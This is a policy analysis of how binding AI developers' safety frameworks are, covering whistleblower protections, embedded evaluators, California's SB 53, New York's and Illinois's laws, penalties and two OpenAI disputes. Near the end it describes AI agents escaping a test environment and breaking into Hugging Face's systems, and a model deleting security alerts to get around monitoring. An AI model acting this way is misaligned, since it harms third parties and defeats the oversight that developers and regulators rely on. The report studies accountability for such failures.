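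The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI staff. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, would create one. It would let employees take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. If the company retaliated, they could win their job back with double the pay they had lost. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*.

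*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) ranks it as the strongest federal proposal. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress has to pass that bill, so the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote, but they were still only a proposal in August.

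The federal proposals would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no requirement that 50 people be at risk. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment. They find it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government. The federal standard is better suited to such a warning than California's.

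In the case of the skipped test, the engineer would have a weaker claim under the broader federal standard than under SB 53, unless the missing test concealed a substantial danger. The engineer sees no danger, and no federal law requires the developer to follow its framework.

| | Does it protect the engineer's report of a skipped test? | Protected recipients | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reporting policy | Yes, by company promise | The company's own reporting channels | Apparently some research partners and evaluators |
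| SB 53 with California's general law | Yes, if the test is part of the framework published under SB 53 | Government agencies, managers and colleagues with authority to investigate | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if skipping the test may infringe the AI Act | The company and public authorities; the public in some cases | Yes |
| Proposed federal Act | Probably not, without a substantial danger or a violation of federal law | Congress, the Justice Department and managers | Yes, in the version for the defence bill |

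### What has happened to people who spoke up

In the best-documented dispute at an AI developer, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that the agreements also barred signers from revealing that they had signed.

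SB 53 would solve only part of this problem. It forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, so a developer could not use one to stop a safety researcher from going to the Attorney General. But Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, and the law does not clearly protect that. The Public Press also points out that the law does not address companies taking back equity.

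In a more recent case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who recount the case, argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her colleagues will notice. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI retaliated, and their account doesn't settle why it dismissed her.

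SB 53's rules on proof could help in a case like this, but only if the original complaint qualified. A child safety concern would rarely involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, so the employee would normally need to show a suspected violation of law. Neither of these disputes involved a report that a company broke its safety framework. We won't know how well the new protections work for such a report until someone tests them in court.

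### Assessors who work inside the company

An outside assessor's career doesn't depend on the developer as an employee's does, but until recently assessors usually had far less access than employees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

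Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information. The first results came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

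METR's agreement at least let it disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. The report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If an assessor learned about the skipped pathogen test under similar terms, the public might read that the company had broken a commitment and that some of the evidence was missing. That would be much more useful than saying nothing, but outsiders would have to trust the assessor's judgment of how serious the breach was.

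OpenAI's arrangement from November 2026 is broadly similar. Its four embedded assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope can limit which breaches they discover, because an assessor who examines a model's behaviour may never have reason to ask whether another team completed its required tests.

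In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's team started, Gyges (2026) doubts that embedding can work at all, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

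The objection that access can be revoked is hard to answer, because a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. But ending it after a critical report would be conspicuous, and Anthropic would have to explain why. The social ties exist partly because few people have the expertise to do this work, and a developer could reduce the problem by using several assessors from different backgrounds.

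### Compliance reviews and the duty to report

Much of what embedded assessors do is closer to risk assessment than to auditing. They assess whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work. In a third-party compliance review, reviewers check whether the company did what its framework requires, so the developer that skipped the pathogen test would fail even if its model were safe.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed in a 2025 paper that developers commission such reviews regularly. They expected the reviews to improve compliance and give both managers and outsiders more confidence in it. They also acknowledged the added cost and the risks of exposing sensitive information and damaging the company's reputation. Anthropic already commissions a yearly review of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further when he announced the plan for embedded evaluators in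 September 2026, giving them the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and reporting incidents. In the passage that Gyges quotes, he did not name a regulator to receive those reports.

ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that SB 53 lacks the annual third-party audit requirement in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

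At the federal level, companies have voluntarily promised audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

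None of these voluntary arrangements, as announced, obliges an assessor to report a breach to a regulator, and neither does SB 53. LawAI found that SB 53 also doesn't protect organisations that evaluate models from retaliation, whether they make a report themselves or take part in a government investigation. A developer could retaliate by ending the contract, and the assessor would lose both the income and the access needed to find further breaches.

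Two bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would give outside verification a legal basis. Both rely on independent verification organisations within a system run by a new federal regulator (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Because the evaluators would work for the government, it would know as soon as one of them discovered that a company had skipped a required test. But the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

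## Do US state laws make a developer's own framework binding?

Three US states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the equivalent duty in Illinois begins a year later. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. But the developer still writes the framework, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

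### Which companies and models SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small frontier developer owned by a very large company therefore counts as large.

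The Act requires only large developers to have a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no penalty under it for ignoring these duties.

The computing threshold also limits the duty for large developers, because SB 53 requires their frameworks to cover only their frontier models. Suppose a company skips a promised pathogen test on a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations. The model may be just as dangerous as a larger one, but the company could argue that the Act never required the test. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would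 have to make any change.

### The duty to follow the framework

The Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Because of the words "comply with", a company that promises two weeks of outside testing in its framework and stops after six days violates the Act. If the Act required only publication, the shortened test would be legal.

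The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, securing unreleased model weights, and managing the risks of using its models internally. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for most of them. For example, a developer must explain how it defines its thresholds but can set them where it likes. The law firm Latham & Watkins similarly calls the part of the framework on outside assessors a "self-described policy commitment" in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

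The law therefore binds a developer more tightly when its framework is precise. A company that promises two weeks of outside testing must provide it, while one that promises to "consider outside input where appropriate" has to do almost nothing. That gives company lawyers a reason to remove numbers and deadlines from the next version. It's hard to predict how far they will go, because a detailed framework also helps persuade customers, officials and the company's own staff. A framework that left out one of the ten subjects would probably fail as a "compliant document", which is a separate violation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces early in implementing the law.

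This design has a political explanation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

In another respect, the duty is strict. SB 53 forbids only *materially* false statements, but its requirement to comply with a framework has no such qualifier and no exception for honest mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. On a plain reading, a company that missed a similar deadline in its SB 53 framework today would violate the Act, although the Attorney General might well decide not to sue over a three-day delay.

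The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a defence agency's contract required a developer to deliver a model before it could finish the tests in its framework, the developer could argue that the contract took precedence.

### False statements about compliance

SB 53 separately forbids a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it has implemented its framework or whether it has complied. A company that stopped its outside testing after six days and then said it had lasted two weeks would probably violate both this rule and the duty to comply.

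The Act excuses a false statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a spokesperson announces the two-week test after checking a log that someone on the testing team had falsified. The spokesperson was honest and had a sensible basis for the claim, so the exception should apply. If the spokesperson had sincerely assumed the test ran for two weeks without asking anyone, good faith might not be enough. A manager who knew the test had lasted only six days could not use the exception.

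The exception covers only the statement. Even if the company innocently misreported the test, it still failed to comply with its framework by stopping the test early.

When large developers deploy a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. A company that skipped a test could leave it out of the summary, but if the summary implied that the testing was complete, the Attorney General could argue that it was misleading.

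Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a dispute reaches court.

### What the Attorney General can do

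California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

SB 53 doesn't define severity. A court might look at how dangerous the model was, how long the lapse lasted, or whether anyone broke the rule deliberately. These factors can support different conclusions. If a manager knowingly cancelled a pathogen test and the model turned out to be harmless, the company could call the violation minor because nobody was at risk, and the state could call it serious because the manager did it on purpose.

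Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer, competitor or outside tester with proof of a breach could only pass it on. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, while California's SB 53 has no comparable statement. That omission leaves more room for lawsuits under other statutes, especially as SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies, but it does not itself give anyone a right to sue.

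Under section 22757.15, the Attorney General can seek only monetary penalties. An order to run the missing test, withdraw the model or pause training would need another legal basis, such as California's Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 also doesn't create a team of inspectors, so the state would have to learn of a breach from published documents, company reports or an employee who came forward.

### How much a breach could cost

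The lowest annual revenue a large developer can have is just over $500 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore just under 0.2% of its revenue:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002, or 0.2%

A company of that size takes in $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is 0.01% of revenue, or about 53 minutes' worth. Because the limit is fixed, its share of revenue shrinks as the developer grows.

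The total penalty depends on the number of violations, but SB 53 has no definition of a violation and no rule for counting them. Suppose a developer skips the separate tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks that its framework requires before release, then sells the model for 90 days before anyone finds out. A court could count one violation for the release, three for the missed tests, or 90 for the days the model was on sale.

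| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty in California | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the release | 1 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| One for each skipped test | 3 | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| One for each day on sale | 90 | $90 million | 18% | 0.9% |

The developer would argue that it committed only one violation, since the Act penalises failure to comply with the framework as a whole. The state could reply that the company broke three separate promises in its framework. It could also cite the Act's instruction that courts interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

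Counting each day of a breach as a separate violation looks harder to defend. The New York and Illinois laws impose a penalty of $1,000 "for each day" that a developer fails to file a registration document, but neither uses those words for a broken framework, and legislators would probably have included them if they had wanted a daily penalty there too. California's Act contains no daily penalties. The most natural reading seems to be that each broken promise is one violation, which would put the maximum penalty for most breaches in the low millions of dollars. A false statement about the tests could add as much as $1 million more.

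The maximum penalty for one violation is small compared with what a developer might gain by releasing early. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $384 million every two weeks. If skipping a two-week test raised revenue over that period by 0.3%, the increase would exceed the penalty. A company that considered only these two amounts would skip the test, particularly since the state might never find out.

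Besides the fine, a developer that is sued would have to pay lawyers and might have to hand over internal documents, and a court could rule publicly that it broke its own safety rules. Making a breach unlawful also gives employees legal protection for reporting it. For a very large company, these effects are likely to matter more than the fine.

### New York lowered its penalties

The bill New York's legislature originally passed allowed much larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, those fines would have been 2% and 6% of a year's revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance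 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to California's law.

The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law also dropped the outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts.

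Much of the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 word for word. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same duty to comply with the framework, and the same ban on false statements, including the good-faith exception. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which should include any model sold nationwide.

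California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework made up mostly of general aspirations might therefore meet California's requirement but not New York's.

New York also has a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, but the law does not define a "subsequent" violation. If a developer is sued once for skipping three tests, and the second and third count as subsequent, the maximum is $7 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others). If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier court ruling, the maximum is $3 million, as in California.

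A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. Large developers must register with the office every two years and pay its costs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. But the department's own penalties concern registration, and the Attorney General still has to go to court to penalize a developer for breaching its framework.

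The rulemaking power may be more important. The office can consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, including a duty to send it the framework or to provide information after an incident. It might use this power to ask for evidence that a company kept specific commitments, which California's Act doesn't provide for.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

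| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the framework begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
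| Private right to sue | Not mentioned for framework breaches | Expressly none | Expressly none |
| Annual compliance audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Few people outside a company can tell whether it kept its promises, and the audit addresses this problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

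The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, one of which is to follow its framework. That standard allows a favourable overall verdict despite a broken promise. The report must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. An auditor who compared the two-week promise with the testing records should notice that the testers stopped after six days. Whether the public would read about it would depend partly on whether the auditor considered the missing eight days material.

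The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency. The auditor has no duty to contact the authorities directly, but the developer can't lawfully suppress an unfavourable report. Skipping the audit also carries a penalty.

Latham & Watkins expects the pool of suitable auditors to be small at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. It advises developers to start looking for an auditor well before 2028.

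Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. If California's Attorney General declined to sue over a breach, New York's or Illinois's could still sue once that state's law applied.

Penalties from different states could also add up. Suppose that in 2028 a developer skips one test and falsely claims to have run it. If each state counted two violations, the developer could owe up to $2 million in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois. The total of $10 million would be 2% of revenue for the smallest covered company, but 0.1% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

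### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted developers to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

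When the Hugging Face incident occurred a month earlier, no rule required OpenAI to run its new monitoring. Under the proposed amendment, a company in the same position would violate the law regardless of what its framework contained. The state would set part of the standard itself, and a developer could not avoid that part by leaving it out of its framework.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI has said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But SB 53's framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If California kept that limit, start-ups would be exempt from the new rules too. If it didn't, the objection would be much stronger. Kimura accepted that the proposal could both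 benefit OpenAI and provide protection that advanced models need.

The additions that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes would not raise the penalty or settle how to count violations. Paying the fine might still cost a developer less than complying with the new monitoring duty. Singer and colleagues write that California will also need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

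### Could federal law override the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, so its future depends partly on the federal government.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that the order worried officials in California, which had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state statute.

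The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026). The argument is strong against a president acting alone but weaker against an agency, because Congress can authorise agencies to make rules that override state law.

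Congress could pre-empt these state laws. In June 2026, Republican representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would do so for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" during that period. This would very likely cover SB 53, which would not be repealed, but California could not sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework while the pre-emption lasted.

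The draft would replace the state duties with some federal ones, requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators have considered a tougher approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that their draft would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions, whatever its own policies promise. A developer could therefore violate that duty while following a weak framework, and breaking a strong framework might be evidence of carelessness without being a violation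 in itself. The possibility of a blocked release would deter a large developer much more than a $1 million fine.

Neither draft had become law by the end of November 2026, so SB 53 remained enforceable and New York's law was due to take effect in January.

Illinois can let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own requirements if that standard is at least substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate Illinois law. California has a similar option, but only for incident reports. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary federal review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins, but a voluntary review would not meet Illinois's audit requirement.

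## What followed when OpenAI was accused of breaking its own policies?

Two accusations against OpenAI in 2026 led to very different results. In February, a watchdog group said the company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied this, and California's Attorney General would not say whether his office was investigating. In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging, among other things, that the company had broken its internal policies. He brought the suit under two general laws that are much older than SB 53.

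### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about a month after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes it as the first release the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests.

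The Preparedness Framework deals with two risks from a model that is good at hacking. Criminals could misuse it, or it could be misaligned and act against its developer's wishes, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. OpenAI had prepared extensively for misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and testers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past one of its filters.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. The group said OpenAI had failed to keep commitments that SB 53 had made legally binding, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

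### Two readings of the framework

The argument is about "long-range autonomy", a term that appears in some of the framework's relevant passages but not in others. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack, without a human directing it.

| Passage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework: safeguards for High cybersecurity | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy |
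| Framework: risks of High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
| Framework: response to long-range autonomy | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, require a misalignment safeguards report |
| System card: OpenAI's reading in February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

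The Midas Project interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model that reaches High in cybersecurity, whether or not it is autonomous. OpenAI thinks the safeguards are necessary only if the model is also capable of long-range autonomy. It conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest otherwise, and it promised to clarify it in future versions.

Parts of the framework support OpenAI. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a risk could lead to harm. If a model can't act alone for long enough to cause the harm, it makes some sense that it wouldn't need safeguards against doing so.

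But the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make when it argues that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. Those claims belong in a safeguards report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. This suggests that OpenAI should have written a report showing that the model lacked autonomy, instead of treating the lack of autonomy as a reason not to write one.

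*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, offers some evidence of how the text looked to a reader before the dispute. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added the word "probably". That reading matches the Midas Project's, though the hedge gives OpenAI's claim of ambiguity some support. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed them, and that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

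The disputed rule applies to use of the model inside OpenAI, although public discussion focused on the release. If there was a breach, it happened when OpenAI's staff began using the model on a large scale. OpenAI could therefore have broken the framework even if it released the model to customers with every safeguard required for external deployment.

### Whether the model was autonomous

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company used proxies because it had neither a robust test nor a set threshold for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, since a less advanced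 predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The results in the system card are mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, it found a key in a log, used the key to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then finished the attack. This shows some skill at getting around monitoring, but not that the model would act against its developer, because testers had told it to attack the network. However, the model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks from the security company Irregular.

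OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. It had no robust test for autonomy, so applying the same standard there would probably have required it to add the safeguards. The framework doesn't explicitly require equal caution for both, but the inconsistency weakens OpenAI's defence.

OpenAI did monitor its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, that statement is close to an admission that OpenAI did not meet the requirement.

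### What happened after the accusation

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of February, nobody with authority over OpenAI had publicly decided whether the accusation was true.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to investigating potential noncompliance, whether an employee reports it or the company learns of it another way, and to taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms a breach. Anthropic makes the same promise in almost the same words. But OpenAI publicly maintained that it had not broken the framework, so in its view only the wording needed correcting.

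The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. The criticism is reasonable because OpenAI had noticed the problem by the time it published the system card. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little.

Much of the evidence in this dispute came from OpenAI itself. SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, as ARI warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Outsiders would have had less evidence if OpenAI had left its explanation of the framework's wording out of the system card, so a less candid company might have avoided the dispute altogether.

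### From the Hugging Face intrusion to a lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents during testing, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The misalignment safeguards at issue in February are meant to prevent a model from escaping its restrictions like this. But the July agents ran on different, experimental models, so their escape does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework when it deployed GPT-5.3-Codex.

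OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition said OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither Iowa nor Pennsylvania has a law like SB 53, but both can enforce these general laws against an AI developer.

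California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that included security commitments and a committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

On 30 September, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the state was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI announced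 the incident.

### What California alleges and what OpenAI has admitted

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the intrusion as "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

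OpenAI has admitted many of the basic facts but disputes what they imply about the company. The table draws on the complaint and on accounts of it in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

| Subject | California's allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
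| The intrusion | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days | Admits that its models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own |
| Other incidents | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 cases | Acknowledged the total to investigators, according to the complaint |
| Public statements | OpenAI misled people about its monitoring and the security of its tests | Says it has been transparent and has published detailed technical and independent reports |
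| Its own policies | OpenAI failed to comply with them | No specific reply in the statement that Boone quotes |
| The investigation | OpenAI withheld detailed information | Says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office |

No court had ruled on any of these allegations when California filed the complaint. Six days later, Bonta repeated the central allegation in a newsletter, that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

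The claim most relevant to safety frameworks is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state does not name those policies in the complaint's introduction. They could include the Preparedness Framework, but "internal" could also mean rules that OpenAI never published. This matters because SB 53 makes only the published framework binding. The state will also have to show that each rule existed at the time. OpenAI's requirement to monitor its most capable training runs, for example, was introduced later.

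The state contrasts this claim with OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Breaking a private rule may only be careless, but it may also be deceptive if the company has told customers that it follows the rule.

OpenAI's framework calls for dangerous-capability tests on versions of a model that rarely refuse, so removing refusals for such a test is normal practice. This weakens another criticism in the state's complaint, that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during experiments and training. The more serious question is whether OpenAI contained and supervised the models well enough after removing their safeguards.

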